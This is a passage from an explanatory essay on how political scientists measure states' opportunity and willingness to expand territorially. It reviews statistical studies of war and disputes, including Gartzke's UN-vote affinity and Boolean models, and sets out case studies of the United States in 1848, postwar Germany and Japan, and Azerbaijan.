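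Other researchers compare two states' full sets of alliances, on the theory that governments with similar friends want similar things. Gartzke objects that governments choose alliances strategically, sometimes to influence how others see them. In August 1939, Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact, which the Correlates of War project counts as a type of alliance. The two governments still wanted different things, and Germany invaded the Soviet Union less than two years later.

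Gartzke prefers to use votes in the United Nations General Assembly. The measure, called affinity, is a rank correlation between two states' votes over a year. It is high if they tend to support, oppose and abstain on the same resolutions. Gartzke uses the previous year's votes to explain each year's disputes, because a dispute may lead two governments to vote against each other and so lower that year's score.

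John Oneal and Bruce Russett, who attribute the peace between democracies to democracy itself, argued that affinity mostly reflects a state's type of government. They found that democracy, trade, alliances and a few other factors account for about 42 percent of the variation in affinity. Gartzke replied that this leaves more than half unexplained, and found that the unexplained part still predicts disputes. Democracy may also change what governments want, so the 42 percent is not necessarily a flaw in the measure.

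Another weakness is that the agenda changes. Suppose two governments always agree about decolonisation and always disagree about disarmament. If the Assembly votes on 40 resolutions about decolonisation and 10 about disarmament, they agree 80 percent of the time. If it votes on 20 and 30 the next year, they agree only 40 percent of the time, although neither has changed its position.

In 2017 Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten published estimates meant to fix this. They give each government an ideal point, a position on a line, and assume that its votes depend on where it stands relative to each resolution's dividing point. The Assembly votes repeatedly on some resolutions with nearly the same wording, and the estimates use these to compare positions across years. Unlike a correlation between two governments' votes, the estimates also show which government moved.

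Ideal points are a better measure of a government's general outlook, but they are still a poor measure of its territorial aims. They mostly separate governments that support the American-led order from those that oppose it, so two governments can have similar ideal points and still want the same territory.

Declared territorial claims are mainly evidence of a state's aims. The Issue Correlates of War project, led by the political scientist Paul Hensel, records a claim only when official representatives of one state explicitly demand land that another state holds or also claims. Each claim therefore has a specific target and a date. Argentina had disputed British control of the Falkland Islands since 1833 but invaded only in 1982, so its claim helps explain the choice of target but not the timing.

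### Unusual military buildups

An increase in military spending is stronger evidence of willingness than a claim, because the government has to give up something else to pay for it. In *Power parity, commitment to change, and war*, Lemke and Werner (1996) used this evidence to test a theory about rising states that challenge a dominant one. They treat power parity, or rough equality of capability, as the challenger's opportunity, and an extraordinary military buildup that exceeds the dominant state's as a sign of the challenger's willingness.

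Military spending usually grows with the economy, so ordinary growth shows little about what leaders want. An extraordinary buildup, one that suddenly outpaces the economy, suggests a deliberate choice. But a challenger that only matches the dominant state's buildup may be reacting to it, so it also helps to compare the two states.

Governments arm themselves out of fear as well as to conquer. France spent heavily on the Maginot Line, its fortifications along the German border, to protect territory it already held. Total military spending therefore does not distinguish defence from preparation for conquest. What a government buys may be more informative, since long-range forces are harder to explain as defence than bunkers are.

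### When one indicator measures both conditions

A military buildup also makes a state stronger, so it is evidence of opportunity as well as willingness. The composite index reflects this overlap because two of its six components are military. Suppose a state has 10 percent of the world total for every component, so its score is 0.10. If it doubles its soldiers and military spending while nothing else changes anywhere, its share of each rises to about 18 percent and its score to about 0.127. A researcher who used the index to measure opportunity and the buildup to measure willingness would count this one event as an increase in both.

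If states that build up their armies then expand, the data fit both the theory that opportunity and willingness are each necessary and the theory that capability alone drives expansion, because the buildup could have either revealed willingness or supplied the capability. Leaving the two military components out of the index helps, because the state's score then stays at 0.10, but the new weapons still make conquest easier.

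Alliances are similarly hard to interpret. An ally may provide bases, fuel and a route for troops, or may promise not to interfere. The German–Soviet pact included a secret agreement to divide much of eastern Europe, which removed the main obstacle to each side's expansion into Poland. The pact is therefore better evidence of opportunity than of shared aims.

Borders also affect both opportunity and willingness. Brochmann, Rød and Gleditsch (2012) observe in *International Borders and Conflict Revisited* that adjacency gives states more chances to interact and arguably makes them more willing to fight. Furlong and colleagues treat shared rivers and scarce water as sources of willingness, but Baker counts waterways under opportunity because a river can also be a transport route. Starr's index of importance includes airports and military camps, which are valuable to hold but are also where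 an army would gather or land.

Capability can also affect how motive is measured. A weak government may keep quiet about a claim against a powerful neighbour because voicing it would invite punishment and achieve nothing. If the government announces the claim after growing stronger, a researcher will record a new aim, even though the government may have held that aim all along and only gained the opportunity to voice it. This error makes capability appear to create ambition, and researchers cannot rule it out using claims data alone.

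### Cheap acts and costly acts

Gartzke's case for using votes to measure preferences depends on the claim that, other things being equal, acts that demand little of the actor are a better guide to preferences than acts that demand a lot. Someone who prefers Ferraris to Fords may still own a Ford because a Ferrari is so much more expensive, so an observer who inferred the owner's taste from the car would get it wrong.

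Suppose one government values a province at 10 and another values it at 3, but either would have to give up 20 to seize it. Neither attacks, so their conduct looks identical even though one wants the province more than three times as much. The difference might become visible if they could express their wishes while giving up almost nothing.

However, an act that takes little effort is also easy to fake. Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. In September 1938 Hitler said that the Sudetenland, a mostly German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, was the last territorial demand he had to make in Europe. He gave up nothing by saying this, and he had a strong reason to want other governments to believe it. German troops occupied Prague the following March.

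Acts that demand little of a government are most informative about its motives when it has little reason to mislead. A government rarely chooses its vote on a disarmament resolution to hide a plan to seize a nearby province, so General Assembly votes are less likely to be deceptive than speeches about borders. But this is largely because the votes concern other subjects, which also makes them weaker evidence about territorial aims. Votes can also reflect outside pressure, since a poor government may vote with the state that sends it aid.

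Private records may be better evidence of motive than public statements, since leaders have less reason to deceive their own staff, but the records still need careful reading. In 1930 the American army and navy approved War Plan Red, a plan for war with the British Empire that included an invasion of Canada. Military staffs prepare for many wars that their governments have no intention of starting, so such a plan is better evidence that someone studied the opportunity than that anyone was willing to use it.

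Costly acts are strong evidence of a government's motives, but their absence is weak evidence. A government that pays 20 for a province shows that it expected the province to be worth about that much, which no speech could prove. If it doesn't pay, it may value the province at less than 20, or it may be unable to afford it.

Gartzke's argument is about preferences, which are close to aims, whereas willingness also depends on what one would have to give up. A Ford owner who wants a Ferrari may not be willing to buy one at that price. Votes and private statements are therefore better for measuring aims, while sacrifices such as a military buildup are better for measuring willingness, provided the researcher can separate the sacrifice from the capability it adds.

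## Statistical tests of the two conditions

Researchers who measure opportunity and willingness separately can test whether states with both act more often than states with only one. Political scientists have run several such tests on wars and smaller military disputes.

### How wars spread

Siverson and Starr studied how wars spread to new participants between 1816 and 1965. They compared states at peace that had a warring neighbour, a warring ally, or both with baseline cases that had neither. They used a border with a warring country to represent opportunity and an alliance with one to represent willingness.

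"Opportunity, Willingness, and the Diffusion of War" (Siverson and Starr, 1990) found that war was substantially more likely to spread to a state as its opportunity and willingness increased, particularly when it had both a warring neighbour and a warring ally. This fits the framework, but it doesn't show that the effects of the two conditions multiply. Suppose 1 percent of unexposed states join a war, along with 3 percent of those with only a warring neighbour and 4 percent of those with only a warring ally. If the effects add, the increases of 2 and 3 percentage points mean that 6 percent of states with both should join. If they multiply, one exposure triples the risk and the other quadruples it, so 12 percent should join. States with both exposures join most often in either case, so only the size of the combined effect can show whether the effects add or multiply.

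Siverson and Starr call the exposures "treatments", as in a medical trial, but nobody assigned them at random. Governments often choose allies because they already expect to fight a particular enemy, and they might have joined the war without the alliance. A simple count of exposed states that joined a war can also include a state that attacked its own ally, as Italy did in the First World War. Italy bordered Austria-Hungary and was its ally, but it stayed neutral in 1914. It entered the war against Austria-Hungary in 1915, after Britain, France and Russia had secretly promised it Austrian land.

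Results for borders have also changed with the data. Starr used border lengths for 1993 and found that longer borders were associated with more conflict, but several measures of willingness were not. Furlong and colleagues used border lengths since 1816 and reported "very different results". A map from 1993 leaves out every border that had moved or vanished by then, so the longer dataset probably deserves more weight.

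### Challengers and dominant states

In *Power parity, commitment to change, and war*, Lemke and Werner complain that most theories of conflict consider only one of Starr's two conditions. They make an exception for power transition theory, which predicts war when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with a dominant state. The theory originally assumed a single world hierarchy, so it applied to only a few great powers. Lemke and Werner replaced this with a series of hierarchies, so that one minor power can also be the dominant state in its area and another its challenger.

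The theory was tested on major powers and a subset of minor ones. War became significantly more likely when the challenger reached parity with the dominant state, the measure of opportunity, and when its extraordinary military buildup exceeded the dominant state's, the measure of willingness.

The result for buildups suggests that motive matters in addition to relative strength, unless the challengers armed out of fear or the new weapons added strength that the measure of parity did not include. Wars between great powers are also rare, so the half of the test that covers them depends on a handful of cases.

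### Preferences or democracy

Democracies rarely fight each other, and there are two main explanations for this democratic peace. One is that elections, laws and habits of compromise restrain democratic leaders who would otherwise use force. Gartzke (1998), in *Kant We All Just Get Along*, suggested instead that democracies may rarely fight because they seldom disagree. The explanations are compatible, but Gartzke's is about aims, while the other is about leaders' readiness to act on their aims.

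Most of democracy's apparent effect on disputes disappeared when a standard statistical model included affinity, Gartzke's measure of how similarly two states vote at the UN. Oneal and Russett got the same result in 1998 but argued that the effect attributed to affinity was due to democracy. In *The Kantian Peace* (1999), they found that democracy, trade and international organisations all make disputes less likely, and not only during the Cold War.

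In 2000 Gartzke replied using their data. The main sample has 17,910 observations from 1950 to 1985, each covering one pair of states in one year. That is about 500 pairs a year, and 100 states alone form 4,950 pairs, so the sample leaves out most pairs in the world. The outcome is whether the pair had a militarized dispute, which can be a threat, display or use of force, or a war.

The model is a logit, a regression that adds up weighted causes and converts the total into a probability. Without affinity, the democracy score of the less democratic state has a statistically significant coefficient of −0.045. When affinity is added, that coefficient shrinks to −0.021 and is no longer significant, while affinity has a highly significant coefficient of −1.13. Gartzke calculated that pairs of states with the most similar votes were 0.43 times as likely to have a dispute as an average pair, and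 pairs with the most opposed votes were almost three times as likely. The most democratic pairs were 0.77 times as likely.

Oneal and Russett had pointed out that democracy, trade, alliances and the other variables predict 42 percent of the variance in affinity. Gartzke then subtracted that part. The remainder, or residual, still predicted disputes, with a coefficient of −1.18.

This was almost certain to happen, as the algebra shows. Suppose the risk of a dispute depends on a score *bD* + *cA*, where *D* is democracy and *A* is affinity. Affinity is the sum of a part that democracy predicts and a residual, so *A* = *kD* + *r*. Substituting gives a score of (*b* + *ck*)*D* + *cr*. The residual has the same coefficient, *c*, that affinity had. Only democracy's coefficient changes, because it now includes *ck*, the effect democracy might have through preferences.

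Gartzke's results follow this pattern, apart from small differences due to the sample. When the residual replaces affinity, democracy's coefficient returns to −0.041 and is significant again. If one state in a pair is fully democratic and the other moves from the bottom of the democracy scale to the top, a coefficient of −0.041 implies that the odds of a dispute fall by about 56 percent, compared with about 34 percent for −0.021. The larger figure is the better estimate of democracy's total effect if democracy makes governments want similar things, while the smaller one is better if something else causes both democracy and similar preferences. The regression cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

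Gartzke therefore tried a more direct test that included both the predicted part of affinity and the residual. Only the residual predicted disputes, which Gartzke took as evidence that democracy does not affect disputes indirectly through preferences. But the predicted part is a weighted sum of variables already in the model, so it had little independent variation from which to estimate its effect. Its coefficient was −0.39 (standard error 1.11), with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −2.6 to 1.8, so the indirect effect could be large or absent.

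Gartzke has a stronger point about consistency. Russett, Oneal and David Davis had used similar variables to account for 63 percent of the variance in shared membership of international organisations, more than for affinity, yet they concluded that shared membership contributes independently to peace. Gartzke also showed that wealth, alliances and a few other variables account for about 45 percent of the variance in democracy, so democracy is open to the same objection as affinity. After Gartzke removed that part, democracy narrowly missed significance as a predictor of disputes, with a p-value of 0.055 against the usual threshold of 0.05.

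The results for democracy also depend on small choices about the data. In 1999 Oneal and Russett used a different estimation method and found that democracy mattered even with affinity in the model. Gartzke found that this result disappeared if he used the previous year's votes or filled in values for 1964, when the Assembly recorded no votes. Affinity remained significant in every version he tried. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that states with similar preferences have fewer disputes with each other, but it doesn't show how much of that similarity comes from democracy.

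### Adding and multiplying

Ordinary regression adds causes together, whereas the framework multiplies them. Suppose equal numbers of states have both conditions, only opportunity, only willingness, and neither. All the states with both conditions expand, and no others do. In a linear regression on these data, each condition adds 50 percentage points to a starting value of −25 percent. The regression therefore predicts a 75 percent chance of expansion for states with both conditions, 25 percent for states with only one, and −25 percent for states with neither.

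A logit model cannot produce negative probabilities, and while probabilities are low, the effects of its variables roughly multiply. In Gartzke's equation with affinity, when all the other variables are zero, raising affinity from 0 to 1 lowers a pair of states' yearly risk of a dispute from 2.3 to 0.7 percent if they are not neighbours, and from 12.7 to 4.5 percent if they are. The risk falls by roughly two-thirds in each case, but neighbours start from a higher risk, so similar preferences prevent many more disputes between them.

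However, a logit lets plenty of one condition make up for a lack of the other. In the same equation, two distant states with an affinity of −0.63 have a 4.5 percent risk of a dispute, the same as two neighbours that vote identically. This trade-off may be reasonable for distance, which seldom makes a fight impossible, but it is wrong for a necessary condition.

Signorino and Yilmaz (2003) point out that using the wrong mathematical form in a linear regression is a type of omitted variable bias. In the example of the four groups, the omitted variable is opportunity times willingness. A researcher with two yes-or-no indicators can fix the problem by adding that product to the regression. This fix is harder with graded measures such as distance and affinity, because their product is unlikely to have exactly the shape the theory requires.

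### Braumoeller's Boolean model

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller built the multiplication into the regression itself. Braumoeller (2004), in *Boolean logit and probit in Stata*, gives the formula for an outcome that needs two causes at once:

Pr(y = 1) = Φ(β₁x₁) × Φ(β₂x₂)

Here y = 1 means the event occurs. For a test of the framework, x₁ holds the facts that affect opportunity, such as distance and military strength, and x₂ holds the facts that affect willingness. The weights β₁ and β₂ turn each set of facts into a score. The function Φ turns each score into a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 1 becomes 0.84 and a score of −2 becomes 0.02.

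The Boolean model differs most from an additive model when the two conditions are unequal. Suppose one state scores 0.5 on both opportunity and willingness, while another scores −2 on opportunity and 3 on willingness. Each state's scores add up to 1, so an additive model gives both an 84 percent probability of expanding. The Boolean model gives the first state a 48 percent probability and the second only 2 percent, because the second almost certainly lacks an opportunity.

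Researchers observe only whether a state acts, so they have to estimate the probabilities of both conditions from that outcome. If a set of weights gives the two conditions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 for a state, its predicted chance of acting is their product, 0.28. The state contributes 0.28 to the calculation if it acts and 0.72 if it does not. The computer multiplies the contributions of all the cases and looks for the weights that make the result largest.

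The method also works for causes that can replace each other. The program can combine up to five causes, so researchers could model several routes to opportunity alongside a single measure of willingness.

Braumoeller demonstrates a combination of this kind with a 1998 poll about whether President Clinton should stay in office if found guilty of obstructing justice. In the model, a respondent wants Clinton to stay if they find his values acceptable and accept at least one of three excuses. The model correctly predicted 182 of 239 answers, or 76 percent. That would be impressive if opinion was evenly split, but if about three-quarters of respondents gave the same answer, predicting that answer for everyone would do about as well.

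Braumoeller (2003), in *Causal Complexity and the Study of Politics*, applied the method to the start of international disputes. Theory and case studies had led to different conclusions from statistical studies about the role of capabilities and willingness. Braumoeller attributed the difference to the additive form of the statistical models and argued that a Boolean model resolves it. This is plausible because an additive estimate of capability's effect averages over willing and unwilling governments, while historians usually study governments that were willing to act. But the Boolean model could reconcile the two literatures even if its assumptions were wrong.

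Braumoeller and Carson (2011), in *Political Irrelevance, Democracy, and the Limits of Militarized Conflict*, reanalysed a prominent study of how disputes begin. Researchers often drop "politically irrelevant" pairs of states, usually those that are far apart and include no major power, because they assume such pairs have no opportunity to fight. Braumoeller and Carson found that distance does not reduce conflict enough to justify dropping these pairs. They also found that irrelevance and shared democracy together set an upper limit on the probability of a dispute, instead of subtracting a fixed amount from it.

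The product formula implies an upper limit on the probability of a dispute. If distance limits that probability to 3 percent for two rivals, no amount of hostility can raise it further. Under an additive model, enough hostility would cancel the effect of distance.

### Pairs that cannot fight and pairs that do not

The split-population model that Clark and Regan use also estimates a hidden opportunity, but it adds information about time. Let δ be the probability that a pair of states is able to fight, and let S(T) be the share of able pairs that are still at peace after T years. A pair can be at peace after T years because it is unable to fight, or because it is able but has not yet fought:

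P(peace until T) = (1 − δ) + δ × S(T)

A pair that has fought must have been able to fight, but for a peaceful pair the model gives only the probability that it is able to. In the earlier example, 30 percent of pairs are able to fight, and each of these has a 10 percent chance per year of a first fight. The probability that a pair is able to fight then falls from 30 percent to 13 percent after ten years of peace, and to about 2 percent after thirty.

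Some peaceful pairs of states could clearly fight, however. Norway and Sweden share a long border and have not fought since 1814. A researcher who looked only at the length of their peace would class them as unable to fight.

The simplest split-population model also treats inability as permanent. This is a poor assumption over long periods, because technology and alliances change what states can reach. The United States could hardly have fought in Afghanistan in 1850, but it invaded in 2001.

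Other researchers have since adopted the approach. In *Modeling Two Types of Peace*, Bagozzi, Hill and colleagues (2015) recommend a version for outcomes with several levels, such as peace, a minor dispute and war, which keeps information about how serious a conflict became that a yes-or-no outcome discards. They call the data "zero-inflated" because there are more peaceful cases than a single process would produce.

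### Why hidden conditions are hard to estimate

When a state does not act, the data don't show which condition was missing. A 10 percent rate of disputes could mean that 20 percent of pairs of states had an opportunity and half of those were willing, or that half had an opportunity and 20 percent of those were willing. To tell these apart, a researcher needs variables that affect one condition but not the other.

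Capability is hard to assign to one condition because it may affect both opportunity and willingness. Suppose the dispute rate equals opportunity multiplied by willingness, and a larger army goes with a rise in that rate from 10 to 20 percent. The army may have doubled opportunity from 0.2 to 0.4 while willingness stayed at 0.5, or it may have doubled willingness from 0.5 to 1 while opportunity stayed at 0.2. Braumoeller recommends including such a variable in both the opportunity and willingness parts of the formula, but warns that if the two parts contain exactly the same variables, only the assumed shape of the curves separates them.

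In *Unreliable Inferences About Unobserved Processes*, Rainey and Jackson (2017) show how serious this problem can be. They simulated data with known effects, then fitted models of this kind with slightly wrong curves. When one variable affected both hidden outcomes, these small errors in the curves produced large biases, which a bigger sample did not remove. The same errors did little harm when the researcher could observe both outcomes directly. Nobody knows the exact curve for a government's willingness, so curve errors of this size are unavoidable in practice.

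Braumoeller and Kirpichevsky, in *Leveraging Qualitative Knowledge*, report simulations in which Boolean probit did much better. They created 1,000 datasets of 1,000 observations each, including a variable that affected both hidden causes. The method's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true values about 95.6 percent of the time. But they generated the data with the same curves they then fitted. This shows that the method works when its assumptions are right, which is compatible with Rainey and Jackson's finding that it can fail when those assumptions are slightly wrong. Boolean estimates are therefore most credible when different variables drive opportunity and willingness, and least credible for separating capability's effect on opportunity from its effect on willingness.

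Historians could in principle supply the missing information. Sanford Gordon and Alastair Smith proposed using expert judgements about which of several possible causes produced an event. Braumoeller and Kirpichevsky tested one version and found that it needed judgements on nearly all the cases with a discernible cause. When experts identified only half of these cases, the confidence intervals contained the true values only about 80 percent of the time.

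This kind of help is even harder to get when an event needs both causes. Every event that happened had both causes, so the useful information is about why other events did not happen. Braumoeller and Kirpichevsky observe that hardly anyone has written a detailed study of why the United States did not ask the International Monetary Fund for a loan in a particular year. Historians also write far more about invasions than about the many years in which a state left its neighbour alone.

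### States that avoid crises they expect to lose

Governments also anticipate how others will respond, and this can reverse the apparent effect of willingness. *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (Fearon 1994) studies defenders that threaten force to deter an attack. Its model implies that threats made during a crisis should fail more often when the defender showed a strong interest in the stakes beforehand, although such interest is usually expected to make threats more effective. A reanalysis of data on such threats lent support to the model.

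A defender whose interest looks strong faces fewer challenges, but its threats in a crisis can fail more often because the less determined challengers have already stayed away. Suppose there are 100 potential challengers, of which 20 are determined and 80 would give up if threatened. If the defender's interest looks weak, all 100 start a crisis and its threats stop 80 of them, a success rate of 80 percent. If its interest looks strong, only the 20 determined challengers start a crisis, and its threats stop none of them.

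A study of crises alone would therefore get the effect of the defender's willingness backwards. Studies that include peaceful years, as Gartzke's does, are less prone to this error, but they usually treat each government's choice as independent of what it expects the other to do. Signorino and Tarar (2006) consider earlier statistical tests of deterrence highly problematic for this reason. Multiplying two probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because a challenger's willingness depends partly on how it expects the defender to respond.

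### From disputes to expansion

These studies all explain wars or disputes rather than expansion, and many disputes have nothing to do with land or control. Vasquez and Henehan (2001), in *Territorial Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816-1992*, separated disputes over territory from those over a state's policies or regime, and generally found that territorial disputes made war more likely. A study limited to territorial disputes would come closer to explaining expansion, but it would still miss peaceful gains such as the Alaska purchase.

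Data on pairs of states also may not show which state was trying to expand. In Gartzke's analysis, the outcome variable has the same value whether the stronger state threatened the weaker one or the reverse. The analysis can therefore show that neighbours have more disputes, but not that a state became more likely to seize land as its own capability grew.

A state's advantage in capability may even make war less likely while making expansion more likely. Oneal and Russett found that conflict was less likely when one state was much stronger than the other. In Gartzke's estimates, the odds of a dispute are about 14 percent lower when one state is a hundred times as strong as the other than when the two are equal, though the difference just misses statistical significance. Lemke and Werner found that parity makes war more likely. These findings do not show that stronger states expand less, because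 a weak target may give up land without fighting.

Suppose a state makes 100 demands for territory on much weaker neighbours, who concede 90 and fight over 10. It makes another 100 demands on its equals, who concede 20 and fight over 40, and it drops the other 40. War is four times as common between equals. Yet even if the state wins every war, it gains territory in all 100 unequal cases and in only 60 of the equal ones. A researcher who measured expansion by counting wars would conclude that superior strength restrains a state, when in this example it helps the state expand.

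## States that could expand but did not, and states that wanted to but could not

Data on disputes rarely show which government wanted land, or why its leaders held back. Historians of a single country can often learn this from its debates, budgets and treaties. Four cases are useful: the United States and Mexico in 1848, West Germany and Japan after 1945, Azerbaijan and Nagorno-Karabakh since 1994, and American demands for Greenland since 2025.

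The table classifies each case by evidence other than whether the state expanded. Evidence of opportunity includes where the armies stood, who had more weapons and which outside powers protected the territory. Evidence of willingness includes debates, votes and what leaders said they would not do.

| | Leaders willing | Leaders unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| **Opportunity** | Azerbaijan in 2020 and 2023; the United States and new bases in Greenland, 2026 | The United States and central Mexico, 1848; the United States and an invasion of Greenland, 2026; West Germany and Japan, on one reading |
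| **No opportunity** | Azerbaijan in the years after 1994; the United States and the purchase of Greenland, 2025–26 | West Germany and Japan, on the rival reading |

Some states appear more than once because opportunity and willingness depend on the target, the year and the method. In 1848, for example, the United States was willing to take California but not the land around Mexico City.

### Mexico in 1848 and later American targets

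American troops captured Mexico City in September 1847. In *Roundtable 12-5 on The Picky Eagle* (Goddard, Copeland and colleagues, 2021), reviewer Dale Copeland judges that the United States could then have annexed nearly the whole country, and some Americans wanted to. The peace treaty of February 1848 gave the United States only the sparsely populated north.

The historian Elliott West calculates that the United States gained more than 1.2 million square miles between February 1846 and July 1848, the largest expansion in its history. A general reluctance to take land therefore does not explain why it stopped where it did.

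In *The Picky Eagle* (2020), Richard Maass argues that American leaders turned down territory mainly because they feared how its people would affect domestic politics. One fear, which Maass calls "weakening", was that new citizens would strengthen a leader's opponents. Politicians from slave states worried about adding Canada for this reason, and politicians from free states worried about Florida and Texas. The other fear, "worsening", was that new citizens would change the country's identity. Democracy strengthened both fears because the people of an annexed territory could expect to vote one day. Xenophobia made many leaders regard Mexicans as unfit to vote.

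Some Americans said openly at the time that they wanted Mexico's land but not its people. The *Louisville Democrat* praised the new border with Mexico for taking "all of the territory of value we can get without taking the people". Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina told the Senate in January 1848 that the country had only ever brought white people into the Union as citizens and should not start admitting Mexicans. Calhoun had negotiated a treaty to annex Texas four years earlier, so he did not object to expansion in general.

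Comparing the parts of Mexico that the United States took with the parts it left is useful because the same army had beaten the same enemy in the same war. The United States took about half of Mexico's land, counting Texas, but only about 1 percent of its people. However, sparsely populated land is also easier to hold, so a government concerned only with military difficulty might have drawn a similar border to avoid years of guerrilla war around Mexico City. The border therefore fits both explanations, and the case for Maass's depends on what leaders said.

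President James Polk had another reason to accept the treaty. He wrote in his diary that if he rejected it, Congress would probably refuse him the men and money to continue the war. This was a limit on willingness, because the country could have paid for more fighting. If Congress had cut off the money and the army had gone home, the limit would have become one of opportunity.

The Dominican Republic is in some ways a clearer case than Mexico because annexing it would have taken so little military effort. Its president agreed to annexation in 1869, and President Ulysses Grant wanted it. The Senate split 28 to 28 the next year, well short of the two-thirds that a treaty needs. Senator Charles Sumner, who led the opposition, called the United States "an Anglo-Saxon republic". Race was not the only objection, since senators also suspected that speculators were behind the deal.

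Maass also compares Cuba with Hawaii. The United States annexed Hawaii in 1898 but declined to annex Cuba after driving Spain out that year. Both cases involved the same president, Congress and war, and opponents called both populations unfit for citizenship. Cuba had 1.6 million people, and Congress expected them to remain. Hawaii had about 110,000, and supporters of annexation claimed that white settlers would soon outnumber the other residents.

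Cuba and Hawaii also differed in other ways. Congress had promised Cuba independence when it voted for war, and Bartholomew Sparrow, another reviewer, attributes this more to sympathy for the Cubans than to racism. Copeland thinks that fear of Japan was decisive for Hawaii. Only about 6,700 of Hawaii's people were white, so the prediction of a white majority there was probably optimistic.

Copeland objects more broadly that Maass's theory may be impossible to refute. Maass can conclude that the domestic costs of annexing Hawaii were low enough because Congress accepted it, but he could have concluded that they were too high if Congress had rejected it again, as it had earlier in the decade. Maass replies that the theory would have failed if leaders had turned down territory mainly because it was worthless or too hard to conquer. This is a fair answer for the refusals but less convincing for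 the annexations, where it is still hard to judge how heavy the domestic costs were without knowing the result.

Maass examined 23 decisions about annexation and compared his theory with "profitability theory", which says that states take land when the material gains exceed the military costs. Profitability theory fits the outcome in 13 cases and Maass's theory fits all 23. Maass's theory considers domestic costs as well as material gains and military costs, which gives it more ways to fit and makes its better record less impressive. Evidence about how each decision was made is more persuasive. By Maass's count, it favours his theory in 15 cases and never favours profitability theory.

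Annexation is also narrower than expansion. Maass counts territory as annexed only if the state absorbs it, so he classifies the American colony in the Philippines as imperialism. Cuba became formally independent, but from 1903 a treaty restricted its dealings with other powers and let the United States intervene. Both cases count as expansion if the term includes control over people and foreign affairs. Xenophobia therefore seems to have limited the form of American expansion in these places more than its extent. Mexico is a better example of restraint because American troops left in 1848 and the Mexican government kept control of its foreign policy.

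### West Germany and Japan after 1945

By the 1970s West Germany and Japan had two of the world's largest economies. Both had conquered large empires within living memory, but neither was now trying to take land by force. One explanation is that defeat had changed what their leaders and voters were willing to do. Japan's 1947 constitution renounced war, and Japan spent little on its military for decades. On this reading, both states had the opportunity to expand but not the willingness.

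Another reading is that West Germany and Japan had the capability to expand but little opportunity. West Germany had no army until 1955, and it then placed most of its forces under NATO command. The Soviet army protected its eastern neighbours from attack, and its main western neighbours were allies. Japan faced the Soviet Union, China and South Korea, where American troops were stationed. American officials drafted Japan's constitution during the occupation, so its text is poor evidence of what Japanese leaders wanted in 1947.

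American protection may also have reduced Japan's willingness to expand. In the 1930s Japanese leaders wanted an empire partly to secure oil and other raw materials. After 1945 Japan could buy these on world markets while the American navy kept the sea lanes open. A government that can buy oil safely has less reason to conquer territory for it, even if its leaders are no more peaceful than before.

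West Germany and Japan both kept some territorial aims. West Germany's 1949 constitution called for German unity, and the country accepted its border with Poland as final only when Germany united in 1990. East Germany joined the Federal Republic that year, after the Soviet Union stopped opposing it. This counts as expansion because West Germany gained territory and people, though it did so by agreement. It had been willing to unite with East Germany for 41 years before it had the opportunity. Japan still claims islands held by Russia and South Korea.

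Recent rearmament is a partial test of the two readings. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) reports that Germany spent $114 billion on its military in 2025, the fourth-highest total in the world and 118 percent more than in 2016 after inflation. German spending rose from 1.1 to 2.3 percent of GDP, passing 2 percent for the first time since 1990, and the government has pledged to reach 3.5 percent by 2029. Japan spent $62.2 billion, 61 percent more than in 2016. This was 1.4 percent of its GDP, the highest share since 1958.

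This fits the idea that American protection had substituted for German and Japanese arms. A SIPRI researcher quoted in StratPost's *SIPRI: Global Military Spending Rises in 2025* says that spending by NATO's European members reflects both a pursuit of self-reliance and American pressure to contribute more. SIPRI attributes Japan's buildup to perceived threats from China and North Korea. Japan is buying long-range missiles, which could support an attack as well as deter one, but neither Germany nor Japan has threatened to take land with its new forces.

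When a whole region rearms at once, fear of a common enemy is a better explanation than a wish to expand. Germany's military buildup has clearly outpaced its economy, which Lemke and Werner treated as a sign of willingness, but its neighbors have rearmed too. Over the same period, military spending rose from 1.2 to 3.3 percent of GDP in Denmark, which nobody thinks is planning a conquest, and from 1.9 to 4.5 percent in Poland.

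Rearmament has not given Germany much new opportunity to expand either. Its army is better funded, but its spending advantage over Poland has shrunk. Going by SIPRI's figures, Germany spent roughly 3.4 times as much as Poland on its military in 2016 but only 2.4 times as much in 2025.

The peaceful rearmament of Germany and Japan is some evidence that neither is suppressing a wish for conquest, but it cannot show what either would do without American protection. Germany is still in NATO, Japan is still allied with the United States, and American troops remain in both countries.

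Comparing Germany or Japan before and after 1945 holds little constant except the country, because its government, economy, neighbours and allies all changed within a few years, and nuclear weapons appeared. Comparing the two with each other shows that similar restraint followed in different regions and cultures. But both had lost the same war and then had American occupation and protection, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of defeat, occupation and protection. There was no defeated power of similar strength without American occupation or protection to compare them with.

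### Azerbaijan and Nagorno-Karabakh

Nagorno-Karabakh is a region inside Azerbaijan where most people were ethnic Armenians. Azerbaijan lost a war over it that ended with a ceasefire in 1994. Armenian forces then held the region and all or part of seven surrounding districts.

When Azerbaijan later retook this land, it increased the territory it controlled, but only by recovering its own land. The UN Security Council had affirmed Azerbaijan's territorial integrity in 1993, and no UN member, not even Armenia, recognised the breakaway republic of Nagorno-Karabakh. A government may fight for land that the world regards as its own without wanting anyone else's, so the case is weak evidence of willingness to conquer a neighbour.

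Azerbaijan's aim is clear without looking at the outcome. Its governments demanded the land back throughout the ceasefire, and in a study of arms sales to the two countries, SIPRI notes the militarised rhetoric of Azerbaijan's leaders well before 2020. It is almost as clear that Azerbaijan lacked the opportunity early on. It had just lost the war, Armenian forces held high ground, and Russia had a military base in Armenia and a defence treaty with it.

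Oil money then helped Azerbaijan build a much stronger army. Spending in 2020 shows the difference:

| | Armenia | Azerbaijan |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending, 2020 | $634 million | $2,238 million |
| Share of GDP, 2020 | 4.9 percent | 5.4 percent |
| Volume of major arms imports, 2011–20 (Armenia = 1) | 1 | 8.2 |

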